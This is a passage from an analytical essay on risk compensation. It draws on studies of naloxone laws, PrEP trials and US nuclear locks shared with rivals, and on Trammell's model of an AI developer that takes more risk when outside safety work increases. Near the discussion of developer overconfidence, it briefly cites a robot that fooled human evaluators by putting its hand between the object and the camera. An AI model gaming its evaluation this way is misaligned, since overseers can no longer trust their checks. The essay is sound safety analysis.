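Rudolph, Gimbrone and colleagues (2021), in *When effects cannot be estimated*, add that when the last six states adopted naloxone laws, no states without one were left to compare them with. Many states had also passed Good Samaritan laws, which protect people who call for help, at nearly the same time. The researchers therefore asked the narrower question of what would have happened if each state had waited one more year. They estimated 1.51 more deaths per 100,000 people in 2018 (95% confidence interval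 from 0.16 fewer to 3.18 more). They meant the number to demonstrate the method and warned against reading it as the effect of the laws.

The most direct challenge to the finding of harm is *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, in which Alexeev (2026) argues that the study used incorrect law dates and invalid statistical tests. After correcting them, he finds no increase in emergency admissions. According to Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper*, Alexeev also found that 15 states had hospital data missing for some quarters and that the data for ten states didn't match the original. Filter is sympathetic to naloxone programmes, but the reanalysis appeared in an economics journal. It removes much of the support for the claim that naloxone laws made drug use riskier, but it doesn't establish how many lives the laws saved, because little can be inferred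 about deaths from emergency admissions.

### What people did after they received naloxone

Studies that follow individuals avoid most of the problems with studies of state laws. *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training* (Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues, 2023) used roughly yearly interviews with drug users in and around Melbourne to compare 189 people's behaviour before and after training in which they received naloxone to take home. The average number of injections rose from 10.0 to 12.9 a week. After adjusting for changes in housing, income, drug treatment and other circumstances, the rate was 9% lower than before, with a confidence interval from 31% lower to 20% higher. Participants used drugs alone about as often as before, which matters because someone who overdoses alone has nobody to give them naloxone.

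This is evidence against a large response but does not rule out a moderate one. Colledge-Frisby and colleagues also cite a review by Tse and others that found five studies of heroin use after people received naloxone. None showed compensation, though few studies in the review adjusted for other changes in people's lives.

Naloxone can cause severe withdrawal, which gives opioid users a reason not to take more risks when it is available. In the interviews for *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd*, people who had been through this withdrawal said they would go to great lengths to avoid it. All of them denied taking more risks because naloxone was available, although some thought other people might. Like the neck restraint in stock-car racing, naloxone prevents the worst outcome but leaves many of the accident's other bad consequences.

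These results don't give a reliable offset share, because the expected gain is also uncertain. *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths* (Fischer, Asher and colleagues, 2025) puts survival at 98.3% when naloxone came from programmes for people who use drugs, but some of those people would have survived without it. Many of the studies also had outcome data only from participants who came back, typically about a tenth, and people with a rescue to report may be more likely to come back for another kit.

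### Fewer HIV infections, more of other infections

The iPrEx trial provides randomised evidence on the expected gain from PrEP. In *Preexposure Chemoprophylaxis for HIV Prevention in Men Who Have Sex with Men*, Grant, Lama and colleagues (2010) report giving 2,499 men and transgender women either a daily pill or a placebo. There were 36 new HIV infections in the pill group and 64 in the placebo group, a reduction of 44%.

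*Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection* (McCormack, Dunn and colleagues, 2016) reports on the PROUD trial in England, in which about half of 544 men got PrEP at once and the rest got it after a year. The men all knew whether they were getting PrEP. Three men in the immediate group caught HIV, against 20 in the deferred group, an 86% lower rate. Some men in the immediate group seemed to take more sexual risks, but the two groups had similar rates of other sexually transmitted infections.

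A tool this strong can absorb a good deal of extra risk-taking. If $e$ is the fraction by which a tool cuts the risk of each exposure, and $k$ is the factor by which the user increases the number of exposures, then for small risks

$$\text{offset share} = \frac{(1-e)(k-1)}{e}$$

| Cut in risk per exposure | Total risk after exposures double | Offset share |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 140% of the old level | 233% |
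| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 20% | 11% |

The same doubling makes a weak tool backfire but only slightly reduces the benefit of a strong one. Whether sharing a safety tool with a rival AI developer helps therefore depends on how much danger the tool removes as well as how much the rival speeds up. A method that removes nine-tenths of the danger could leave the rival much safer even at twice the pace, provided that the extra speed only multiplies the remaining danger.

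Australian evidence suggests something like this happened with HIV. Holt, Lea and colleagues (2018) surveyed gay and bisexual men in Melbourne and Sydney for *Community-level changes in condom use and uptake of HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis*. Among those with casual partners, consistent condom use fell from 46% in 2013 to 31% in 2017, while PrEP use rose from 2% to 24%. Yet *Population-level effectiveness of rapid, targeted, high-coverage roll-out of HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis* (Grulich, Guy and colleagues, 2018) reports that HIV diagnoses among men who have sex with men in New South Wales, which includes Sydney, fell from 295 in the year before a large PrEP programme to 221 in the year after it recruited its first 3,700 participants. Earlier treatment of people with HIV may have contributed to that fall.

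PrEP doesn't protect against gonorrhoea, chlamydia or syphilis, so any extra exposure to them adds to the harm. Traeger, Cornelisse and colleagues (2019), in *Association of HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis With Incidence of Sexually Transmitted Infections*, followed PrEP users in a programme based in the state of Victoria. Among the 1,378 with earlier test records, the rate of these infections rose by 41% after they joined. PrEP users have frequent check-ups, which find infections that would otherwise go unnoticed. Adjusting for the number of tests reduced the rise to 12%, so most of the apparent increase came from more testing.

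A 12% rise in mostly curable infections is a small harm compared with the many cases of HIV avoided, but an offset share calculated for HIV alone would omit it. Some of that harm also falls on partners, who lose the protection of a condom and may not be taking PrEP themselves. Similarly, if better protection against theft prompts an AI developer to build a riskier model, counting only thefts would miss any accident the model caused.

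Comparisons between PrEP users and other people are also misleading because the two groups may differ in risk before anyone takes the drug. Men in PROUD's deferred group caught HIV at a rate of 9 per 100 people per year, so the trial had attracted men who were already at high risk. Researchers who found more infections among PrEP users in a survey could mistake this selection for a change in behaviour. They could also miss a real change by studying only existing risk-takers, if PrEP leads cautious people to have sex they would otherwise have avoided.

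### What a blinded trial can hide

In iPrEx, neither the participants nor the staff knew who had the real pill, and the staff encouraged everyone to use condoms. Blinding helps measure a drug's biological effect, but people who think they may be taking a placebo have little reason to take more sexual risks, and any who do will be spread across both groups. The trial therefore comes close to measuring the reduction at unchanged sexual behaviour, which is the denominator of the offset share. It could show a large benefit even if users would lose that benefit by taking more risks once they trusted the drug.

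In an open trial such as PROUD, participants know they have the drug, so the result includes any change in behavior that this causes. PROUD found about twice the benefit that the blinded iPrEx trial did, even though risk compensation would reduce the benefit. One likely reason is that many iPrEx participants weren't taking their pills. In the iPrEx drug group, tests found the drug in the blood of only about half of a sample of participants who stayed free of HIV, and in far fewer of those who caught it. People who know they have a working drug may take it more consistently as well as use condoms less often, so the difference between the trials' results doesn't isolate risk compensation.

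*No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial* (Marcus, Glidden and colleagues, 2013) looked for risk compensation in the blinded trial by comparing participants according to which pill they believed they were taking. Those who thought they had the real drug didn't increase their sex without condoms more than the others did. That is reassuring, but a guess about a pill of unproven value is a much weaker belief than a doctor's assurance that it works. An AI developer knows which safety methods it has installed, so its situation is closer to that of the participants in PROUD.

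## Nuclear safety devices shared between rival states

A country that helps an enemy guard its nuclear weapons takes a risk that a doctor prescribing PrEP does not, because an enemy that feels safer might build more weapons, move them closer to the front or keep them ready to fire at shorter notice. The United States has nevertheless given this kind of help to the Soviet Union, Russia and Pakistan. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the Soviet case as a model for AI, on the grounds that the United States may again want to make its competitors safer in its own interest.

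### A lock that needs a code

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that stops the soldiers holding a nuclear weapon from setting it off until someone with the authority to release it sends them the code. In May 1962, Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, proposed fitting these locks to American weapons in Europe. He wanted to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces, whether by a single deranged person or by a unit that fired too early in a crisis, according to *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*, a historical commentary reprinted by OpEdNews. Later locks encrypt information the weapon needs to fire, and some disable the warhead if anyone tampers with it.

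Military planners want nuclear weapons that always work when the president gives the order and never work otherwise, but these aims conflict. A bomb on an aircraft beside a waiting crew is ready within minutes, but is easier to steal or to use in a panic than one in a distant vault. The 1978 *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons*, from the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), calls the need for quick reaction "not by any means compatible" with the requirements for safety. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) likewise describes command systems as a balance between preparing for war and preventing unwanted use.

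A PAL eases the conflict because a unit can keep its weapon near the front while the decision to use it stays in the capital. That also gives governments an opportunity for risk compensation, because an army can station a locked weapon somewhere more exposed without raising the chance of unauthorised use. But the lock doesn't prevent a president from ordering a launch by mistake, and it isn't designed to stop a damaged warhead from exploding.

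### What the United States told the Soviet Union

Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, asks why the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with some countries and withheld it from others. Between 1961 and 1963 it gave the Soviet Union information about basic devices, including the locks known as permissive action links (PALs). Some of this information was shared publicly, as when John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed the locks in a December 1962 speech at the University of Michigan. The United States had a selfish reason to help, since a government might mistake an accidental explosion for an attack and retaliate.

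Ding also gives reasons not to share safety devices. Helping a country protect its weapons may look like approval and encourage others to acquire their own, and it can be politically damaging at home. Another worry is that recipients will adopt riskier nuclear postures once they have better protection against accidents and unauthorised use, which amounts to risk compensation.

His own explanation depends more on the technology. An engineer can learn the idea of a coded lock from a short description. For more complex devices, scientists have to work together to pass on the know-how, and they need to trust one another to avoid revealing weapon secrets. The United States shared complex devices with Russia between 1994 and 2007, but withheld them from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003. The danger of revealing secrets resembles capability spillover, and RAND suggests that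 discussing risk management and incident reporting with China may be safer than cooperating on technical matters.

The Soviet arsenal grew rapidly after 1963. The researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen estimate that it had about 3,300 warheads in 1962 and around 40,000 in the mid-1980s. Soviet missiles also became much quicker to launch. The timing alone does not show that the American advice caused these changes.

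However, the Soviet arsenal had already roughly doubled between 1960 and 1962, and the United States had more than 25,000 warheads. The Soviet Union had strong reasons to catch up whether or not it learned anything about locks, especially after it backed down in the Cuban missile crisis. No well-known history of the Soviet build-up attributes it to American safety advice.

It would be equally hard to credit the advice with making Soviet weapons safer. Soviet leaders worried about losing control of them even before the Cuban crisis. During the crisis, Fidel Castro sent a secret cable urging Moscow to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if American forces invaded Cuba. Soviet leaders were frightened to see how far an ally's aims could differ from their own, and became more determined to keep strict central control, including over nuclear operations with their Warsaw Pact allies. They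 would have had good reason to want locks even without American advice.

### Help for Russia and Pakistan

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the main fear was that someone might steal a warhead or the material to make one. The United States paid for secure transport and storage, and for dismantling weapons. From 1994, American and Russian nuclear scientists also collaborated on monitoring dangerous material and verifying disarmament. They agreed on security rules in advance and focused on procedures and general techniques rather than weapon designs.

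Russia's arsenal then shrank from well over 20,000 warheads in the early 1990s to roughly 4,300 in its military stockpile by 2025, according to independent estimates. The arsenal had grown after the first round of sharing, but the safety work explains neither change. Moscow had promised to withdraw most of its battlefield weapons in 1991 and 1992, before the laboratory exchanges began. Arms treaties and a shortage of money also reduced the arsenal. American payments for dismantling contributed too, but they funded reductions directly, so they provide little evidence of how a government behaves once its remaining weapons are safer.

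David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million since the September 2001 attacks on helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons. The money paid for things like helicopters, night-vision goggles and training, but not PALs, which Washington decided it could not legally share. Pakistani officials suspected that American devices might contain a hidden switch to disable Pakistan's warheads. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory whom Ding quotes from the same article, thought any country that acquired nuclear weapons should get help with locks.

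Pakistan's arsenal grew from a few dozen warheads in 2001 to about 170 in recent estimates, and in 2011 the country tested Nasr, a short-range battlefield missile. Both changes are consistent with risk compensation. But Pakistani officials have presented Nasr as an answer to Indian plans for a rapid, limited invasion, and security equipment such as night-vision goggles seems unlikely to have created demand for it. Greater confidence in the security of the weapons might have made Nasr easier to approve, but there is no public record of a Pakistani official giving that reason.

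| Recipient | American help | What followed | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Information about coded locks and other basic devices | Arsenal grew about twelvefold by the mid-1980s; missiles became quicker to launch | Catching up with the United States |
| Russia, from the early 1990s | Secure storage, joint scientific work, money for dismantling | Arsenal shrank by more than three-quarters | Arms treaties, lack of money |
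| Pakistan, after 2001 | Equipment and training, but no PALs | Arsenal grew several times larger; Pakistan tested a battlefield missile | Rivalry with India |

China is a rough comparison, because the United States refused to share complex safety devices with it. Its arsenal changed little for years afterwards, then about doubled in the early 2020s. Nuclear powers can evidently expand their arsenals quickly without a rival's help on safety. Comparing four countries with such different enemies and budgets can't give an estimate of the offset share, or even show whether it is above zero.

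### More warheads for NATO

The best evidence that locks may have encouraged deployment comes from the United States and its allies. By 1961 the Americans had stationed nuclear warheads with allied forces in NATO, supposedly under American custody. But at some air bases, American personnel didn't control access to the fenced areas around the weapons and relied on local troops to deal with intruders. A task force under General Earle Partridge judged the safeguards on weapons in American hands adequate but, according to OpEdNews, recommended steps to prevent anyone from seizing the weapons assigned to allies.

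The Kennedy administration stopped sending more warheads to allied forces when it took office in January 1961. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy kept the halt in place until plans to install PALs were under way.

On 1 May 1962 officials told senior members of Congress that shipments would resume. *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962), an official record of the meeting, gives figures of about 500 warheads before the halt and roughly 1,580 for allied forces by that July. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, said that the Pentagon had studied the weapons' custody and protection, and that measures to protect them better were in place. The Pentagon now thought the United States should honour its commitments to NATO. Better security and the prospect of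 locks therefore seem to have removed an objection to sending more weapons.

But the locks weren't ready. Gilpatric told the committee that the shipments would go ahead before anyone installed them. Kennedy wanted them first on the Jupiter missiles, and Glenn Seaborg of the Atomic Energy Commission thought even that might take until the following autumn. If there was risk compensation, it began before the locks arrived, and for a time the allies would have about three times as many warheads without the promised protection. An AI developer could make the same mistake by speeding up because it expects a safety method to be ready soon.

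The officials also gave reasons for the shipments that were unrelated to the locks. The United States had sold its allies aircraft and missiles designed to carry nuclear warheads, and refusing to supply the warheads would have looked like bad faith. NATO's commander wanted his own forces to be able to strike Soviet targets, although American forces outside his command already covered about 90% of them. Bundy feared that without the shipments NATO would break up into separate national nuclear forces. The number of warheads depended largely on the aircraft and missiles already in place, so the locks probably affected when the shipments resumed more than how large they were.

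Suppose, though, that locks were responsible for the entire increase from 500 to 1,580 warheads, a factor of 3.16. If a lock cut each weapon's chance of unauthorised use by 90%, the formula used earlier for HIV drugs gives

$$\text{offset share} = \frac{(1-0.9)(3.16-1)}{0.9} = 0.24$$

The extra weapons would have cancelled about a quarter of the benefit. If a lock cut the chance by only half, they would have cancelled 216% of the benefit, leaving the total risk higher than before. Both percentages for the lock are made up for illustration, and nobody knows the true one. The calculation also omits fires, aircraft crashes and deliberate escalation, which all become more likely with more warheads near the front. But if Bundy was right about national nuclear forces, refusing to send the warheads could have created other dangers.

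Kennedy also restricted some deployments. He allowed no two-stage weapons, which include the most powerful hydrogen bombs, on aircraft that stood ready for immediate take-off, and he withheld warheads from Turkish strike aircraft. His June order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), required locks for all weapons "now dispersed and to be dispersed" to NATO commands. The order shows that he expected further deployments to come with locks, but it doesn't show that he would have sent fewer weapons without them.

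Weapons in Europe got priority for locks. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the NATO locks among the country's most urgent projects, while the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on locks for Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States. A historian who found that weapons with locks were usually closer to the enemy could therefore be wrong to conclude that the locks led to the closer placement. Being close to the enemy was a reason to give a weapon a lock, just as being at high risk of HIV is a reason to take PrEP.

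The number of warheads in Europe did keep rising. The National Security Archive's *Are the British More Open about Nuclear History than the U.S* (2015) cites a headline reporting Defence Secretary Robert McNamara's statement that the number in NATO's forces had doubled in five years. But the build-up had started before PALs existed. *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Goodpaster* quotes McNamara's explanation that battlefield weapons entered NATO when its conventional forces were weak and the Soviet stockpile was small. In West Germany, the Americans even deployed the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon that infantry could fire, although PALs were too heavy for it.

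The number of American nuclear weapons in Europe later fell, but the locks stayed in use. Majnemer (2025) puts the remaining bombs at about 100, all with permissive action links (PALs). The locks may have helped end the halt in 1962, but later changes in the number of weapons seem to have had other causes.

Locks also left some dangers of forward deployment in place. In 1986, Daniel Charles of the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that NATO's military commanders would probably decide where nuclear units went in the field and how many aircraft were on nuclear alert. He warned that moving warheads out of storage during a crisis could help cause the escalation that everyone hoped to avoid.

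### Safer from nuclear war, freer to fight small ones

Nuclear rivals could also compensate for lower risk by fighting more instead of building more weapons. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described the possibility in 1965, and it later became known as the stability–instability paradox. If two countries are each sure the other will avoid an all-out nuclear war, both may feel safer starting a smaller war. The usual example is the Kargil war of 1999, when Pakistani troops crossed the line that divides Kashmir, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons.

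S. Paul Kapur argued in 2005 that the paradox doesn't fit this case. Pakistan has the weaker army, so it benefits if India fears that a small war could become nuclear. If nuclear war seemed impossible, India could respond with its full conventional strength. In Kapur's account, Pakistan was bold because nuclear war was possible. If so, a safety device that made escalation less likely would have the reverse of its expected effect and give Pakistan a reason to be more careful.

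The statistical evidence is also weak. Robert Rauchhaus (2009) compared pairs of countries over more than a century. When both had nuclear weapons, war was much less likely, but there was more risk-taking in smaller disputes, as the paradox predicts.

The best test so far is a 2015 study by Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, who used methods better suited to rare events. They found that pairs of nuclear-armed countries were not significantly less likely to go to war, and not significantly more or less likely to have smaller conflicts. Earlier work had implied that such pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. A statistical model can produce such an absurd estimate when the data contain hardly any wars of the relevant kind.

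Their result does not prove the paradox false, because so few countries have nuclear weapons that a real effect could easily go undetected. The result also concerns the weapons themselves, not their safety devices. A test of the devices would have to compare nuclear rivals before and after they adopted them, and there are even fewer such cases.

### Which records could settle the question

Historians could check whether NATO deployments of a weapon rose faster after it received locks than deployments of similar weapons that did not yet have them. This would require yearly warhead counts for each country by weapon type, and the dates on which each type received locks. The Pentagon compiled yearly deployment figures for its 1978 history. But in 2015, according to the National Security Archive, the government refused a request to declassify the numbers for NATO Europe, even though it had just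 released the equivalent figures for surface ships.

Counts alone wouldn't show what Kennedy would have done without the locks. The most useful evidence would be a deployment plan written before officials expected to have PALs, and a later plan in which they raised the numbers and cited the locks as a reason.

The Soviet case would require similar plans from Moscow and evidence of what Soviet engineers knew about locks before the Americans described them. For Pakistan, the most important records would be those of the discussions that led to Nasr. If Pakistani commanders approved the missile partly because they trusted their improved security, that would be evidence of risk compensation. If they chose it before the American equipment arrived, or never mentioned security, the case for blaming the aid would be very weak.

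## One developer with a better safety tool

In the nuclear cases, treaties, budgets and rivalries changed along with the safety devices. A mathematical model can hold those fixed and change only the safety tool. The economist Philip Trammell did this in *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Even with no competitor, the single AI developer in his model can respond to a safety tool by taking so much more risk that the tool backfires.

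### How the developer chooses

People outside the developer first do an amount of safety work, $S$. The developer then picks a level of capability, $C$, which covers both how powerful its AI system is and how widely it deploys it. The system either causes an existential catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe. The chance that everyone survives is

$$P = e^{-C/S}$$

Survival is certain if the developer builds nothing dangerous ($C=0$). It becomes less likely as capability grows, but more safety work slows the decline.

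The developer values the catastrophe at zero and a safe outcome at $C + k$. The constant $k$ is how much better life without AI is than the catastrophe. Trammell measures capability by its benefit to the developer, so one more unit of $C$ always adds one unit of value. The developer therefore maximises

$$e^{-C/S}(C + k)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $C$ to zero gives

$$-\frac{1}{S}(C+k) + 1 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad C^* = S - k$$

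If $S$ is less than $k$, the developer builds nothing. Otherwise, substituting $C^*$ into the survival formula gives

$$P = e^{-(S-k)/S} = e^{k/S - 1}$$

When $k$ is positive, the chance of survival falls as $S$ rises. With $k=1$ and $S=1$, the developer builds nothing and survival is certain. If outsiders double their safety work to $S=2$, the developer chooses $C=1$ and the chance of survival falls to 61%. At $S=4$, the developer chooses $C=3$ and the chance falls to 47%. As $S$ rises further, the chance falls towards 37%.

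If the developer had stayed at $C=1$, survival at $S=4$ would have been 78%, a gain of 17 percentage points from the second doubling. Survival instead fell by about 13 points, so the offset share is about 180%. The offset share is undefined for the first doubling, because the developer had built nothing before it and there was no danger for the tool to reduce. The whole 39% chance of catastrophe after that doubling is new.

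Each safety tool makes the developer more likely to die but also raises its average payoff, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards. At $S=2$ it gives up a certain value of 1 for a 61% chance of 2, which is worth 1.21 on average. At $S=4$ it has a 47% chance of 4, which is worth 1.89 on average.

Trammell chose this setup to isolate risk compensation. The developer does no safety work of its own, so outside help can't crowd any out. It also chooses $C$ after the outsiders have done their safety work. If it had to commit to $C$ first, the offset share would be zero. Real developers and safety researchers keep responding to one another, so Trammell expects reality to fall between these two cases.

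### A cut in the price of capability

Trammell explains the result with the example of a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. If better farming makes carrots cheaper, she can afford more of both. If she wants them in a fixed ratio for a stew, she will buy more of each. If she thinks one is about as good as the other, she will switch to carrots and buy fewer potatoes.

In the model, capability corresponds to the carrots and survival to the potatoes. Doubling $S$ lets the developer have twice as much capability at the same chance of survival, so safety work lowers the risk of any given level of capability. A government that paid for safety work would be subsidising capability, even if it wanted to raise the chance of survival.

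How the developer responds depends on $k$. An extra unit of capability raises the total value, $C+k$, by a proportion of $1/(C+k)$ and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion of about $1/S$, so the developer stops adding capability when $C+k$ equals $S$. If $S$ doubles, $C+k$ must double too. With $k=0$, $C$ doubles and the chance of survival stays the same. With $k=1$, doubling safety work from $S=2$ to $S=4$ triples capability from $C=1$ to $C=3$, so the chance of survival falls.

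| Value of life without AI ($k$) | Survival at $S=2$ | Survival at $S=4$ | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (worse than the catastrophe) | 22% | 29% | 75% |
| 0 (as bad as the catastrophe) | 37% | 37% | 100% |
| 1 (better than the catastrophe) | 61% | 47% | About 180% |

The developer that likes the world as it is has the highest offset share because it was the most cautious to begin with and so has the most caution to give up. It is still the safest of the three at both levels of $S$. Trammell suggests that $k$ might be higher in the United States than in China because Americans are richer, though he adds that the reverse could be true. If $k$ is higher in the United States, a safety tool of this kind would cause more risk compensation in American developers.

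These results don't depend entirely on the formula for survival. If survival is $1 - C^2/S$ and $k=0$, the developer sets $C = \sqrt{S/3}$ and survival stays at two-thirds whatever $S$ is, so the offset share is again 100%. Trammell also lists $S/(C+S)$ as giving the same results, but the developer's response under this formula is more extreme. Once $S$ exceeds $k$, the developer always gains from more capability, so it jumps from building nothing to building as much as it can.

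Which systems a tool protects matters more. Suppose a tool doubles $S$ from 2 to 4 only for systems with a capability of 1 or less, and does nothing for stronger ones. With $k=1$, the developer now does best by staying at $C=1$, and survival rises from 61% to 78%. The offset share falls from about 180% to zero because the tool no longer makes the stronger system safer.

Trammell therefore recommends, all else being equal, tools that do most for the moderately capable systems that developers would deploy anyway. But he also gives a reason to work on the most capable systems. If developers are already trying to make their next product safe, outside help with that product is more likely to crowd out their own safety work. A tool that protects only moderately capable systems is also of little use if someone later builds a more capable system.

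### The performance limit

So far the developer could always gain from more capability. In reality, more capability costs more money, so Trammell caps $C$ at a performance limit. The developer still chooses $S-k$ until it reaches the cap, and then stays there.

| Safety work ($S$) | Capability, no cap | Survival, no cap | Capability, cap of 3 | Survival, cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
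| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 3 | 83% |

With the cap, survival falls while the developer uses extra safety to build more capability, reaches its lowest point at $S=4$, and then recovers because the developer has nothing left to gain from adding more.

The size of a gift therefore matters. A developer at $S=2$ becomes more dangerous if it receives enough help to reach $S=4$, but if it receives enough to reach $S=8$, its survival chance rises from 61% to 69%. Survival would have reached 88% at unchanged capability, so the offset share is still 71%.

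Trammell's example of a U-shape is aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Making them safe enough to use created most of the danger. Later improvements greatly reduced the crash rate per flight, and airlines had little reason to offset them by taking more risks, because even the most reckless flying would make tickets only slightly cheaper and save passengers a few minutes of safety briefing.

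Trammell thinks heroin is still on the downward side of the U. It causes fewer deaths than alcohol because far fewer people use it. He expects that if heroin became as safe as alcohol, it would eventually become more popular than alcohol and kill more people. This thought experiment leaves out the effects of the law and social disapproval, though he attributes much of both to heroin's danger. He also uses distance from the performance limit to explain why NASCAR drivers might compensate more than commuters, but estimates of compensation in racing aren't clearly higher than those for ordinary roads.

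The depth of the U depends on how good AI could be. If $L$ is the performance limit, the lowest chance of survival is

$$P_{\min} = e^{-L/(L+k)}$$

With $L=3$ and $k=1$, that is 47%, and with $L=0.1$ it is 91%. A limit of 3 means the best available AI would be worth three times the difference between life today and the catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to bring cheaper software and better medicine, but nothing on that scale, would put $L$ far lower and should expect a much shallower dip. A developer that expects utopia could put it at 3 or higher. At least within the model, much of the disagreement over whether safety tools could backfire badly is about the value of $L$.

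Trammell points out that a sudden stop at the cap is unrealistic. He expects compensation to fade gradually as a developer approaches its limit. For example, making aeroplanes 1% safer wouldn't make pilots 1% more careless, but it might make them very slightly more careless. He also expects compensation to be only partial in most real cases, partly because many people are already near their limits and partly because they take time to respond.

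### When the developer misjudges its safety

If a developer in the model always thinks outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they really have, it chooses $C = 2S - k$. With $k=1$ and no cap, the chance of survival is then 22% at $S=2$ and 17% at $S=4$, compared with 61% and 47% for a developer that judges outsiders' work correctly.

Constant overconfidence is very dangerous, but it doesn't change whether a new tool raises or lowers survival. A new tool lowers survival more if the developer overestimates the improvement. Suppose a tool raises $S$ from 2 to 3, and the developer, which had estimated $S$ correctly before, thinks it is now 4. The developer chooses $C=3$, and survival falls to 37%. Survival would have fallen only to 51% if the developer had understood the tool. If instead a tool raises $S$ from 2 to 4 but the developer doesn't believe it helps and stays at $C=1$, survival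 rises to 78%.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe several ways safety work could produce this kind of overconfidence. A system can look safe to the people checking it when it isn't. They cite a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluators. A method may also work well on today's systems but fail on more capable ones, and a developer that had only seen it work might still rely on it for those systems.

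Trammell suggests telling developers when their systems are more dangerous than they think, for example by testing the models. One commenter proposed publicising how little a safety project has achieved whenever people believe it has achieved more.

### Whether there is any restraint to relax

The main objection in the comments on *Notes on risk compensation* is that AI developers may not be holding back much. If they are already going as fast as they can, a safety tool can't make them go faster, so all of its protection is a gain. The commenter thought this was true at the time and might remain true until AI either succeeded or ended in disaster.

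In the model, such developers are at their performance limit. They might be there because AI is fairly safe or because they underestimate the danger. With a cap of 3 and $k=1$, a developer that believes $S$ is 8 when it is really 2 will choose $C=3$, and its true chance of survival is only 22%. A tool that doubles the true $S$ to 4 raises survival to 47%, with an offset share of zero. So a reckless rival may be a better recipient for a safety tool than a careful one, because it is already at the cap and can't respond by raising $C$.

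Safety research can also make people more cautious. The commenter imagined a future in which developers do hold back, and thought most of the danger would then come from the least worried one. Research that gave everyone a similar picture of the risks could restrain that developer. The commenter thought much technical safety work already had this effect, in which case it would help even if risk compensation were strong. Trammell replied that this would be great news, and a reason to make sure safety work kept having that effect.

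He largely accepted that AI developers weren't showing much restraint in 2024, but guessed that this could change as the stakes rose. A developer able to build a system that would bring utopia if it worked, but that carried a large risk of catastrophe, might hold back well short of its limit. A better safety tool could then persuade it to go ahead. He stressed that he didn't know whether risk compensation would have a large effect in AI.

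*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a single firm deciding how widely to deploy AI that could cause cybersecurity losses. When the potential losses are severe enough, the firm deploys less as AI becomes more capable, until capability passes a threshold and deployment starts to rise again. Better risk management reduces the losses and leads the firm to deploy more. The paper treats better risk management as a way for firms to get more value from AI, but the increase in deployment is also the first step in risk compensation. Whether total harm rises depends on how much more the firm deploys.

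There are now some signs of restraint among developers. *Charbel Raphael's Shortform*, a series of brief forum posts, cites OpenAI's reported pause in training in August 2026 and Anthropic's commitment to delay deploying highly capable models until its efforts to reduce risk match a competitor's. These examples suggest that safety concerns sometimes slow developers down. But in Trammell's model, backfiring is severe only when a developer is far below its limit, and a temporary pause doesn't show that it is.

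### The dangerous valley

A developer can be better off by its own values even when the chance of survival falls, as the average values of 1.21 and 1.89 showed. Everyone else would have no complaint if they shared those values and had as much to gain and lose. In practice, a developer takes a large share of the profit from a risky AI system but bears a small share of the damage if it goes wrong.

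Guest and his co-authors call the result the "dangerous valley". Even a selfish developer would not release a very unsafe system, because it would expect to lose from doing so. Releasing a very safe system benefits both the developer and society. In a range between the two, releasing the system is worthwhile for the developer but harmful to society. A safety tool that moves a system into this range does more harm than good.

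Suppose a successful release would be worth \$20 billion to the developer and \$30 billion to everyone else. A disaster would cost the developer \$80 billion and everyone else \$970 billion. If $p$ is the chance of disaster, the expected gains in billions of dollars are

$$\text{developer: } 20(1-p) - 80p = 20 - 100p$$

$$\text{everyone else: } 30(1-p) - 970p = 30 - 1000p$$

The developer gains on average if the chance of disaster is below 20%, while everyone else gains only if it is below 3%.

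| Chance of disaster if released | Developer's expected gain | Everyone else's expected gain | Does the developer release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −\$10 billion | −\$270 billion | No |
| 10% | +\$10 billion | −\$70 billion | Yes |
| 2% | +\$18 billion | +\$10 billion | Yes |

A tool that cuts the risk from 30% to 10% leaves everyone else \$70 billion worse off on average, because the developer wouldn't have released the system without it. A second tool that cuts the risk from 10% to 2% turns that loss into a gain. A tool does harm only if it changes the decision to release. If a developer has already released a system with a 15% risk, using the first tool to lower that risk to 10% cuts everyone else's expected loss from \$120 billion to \$70 billion.

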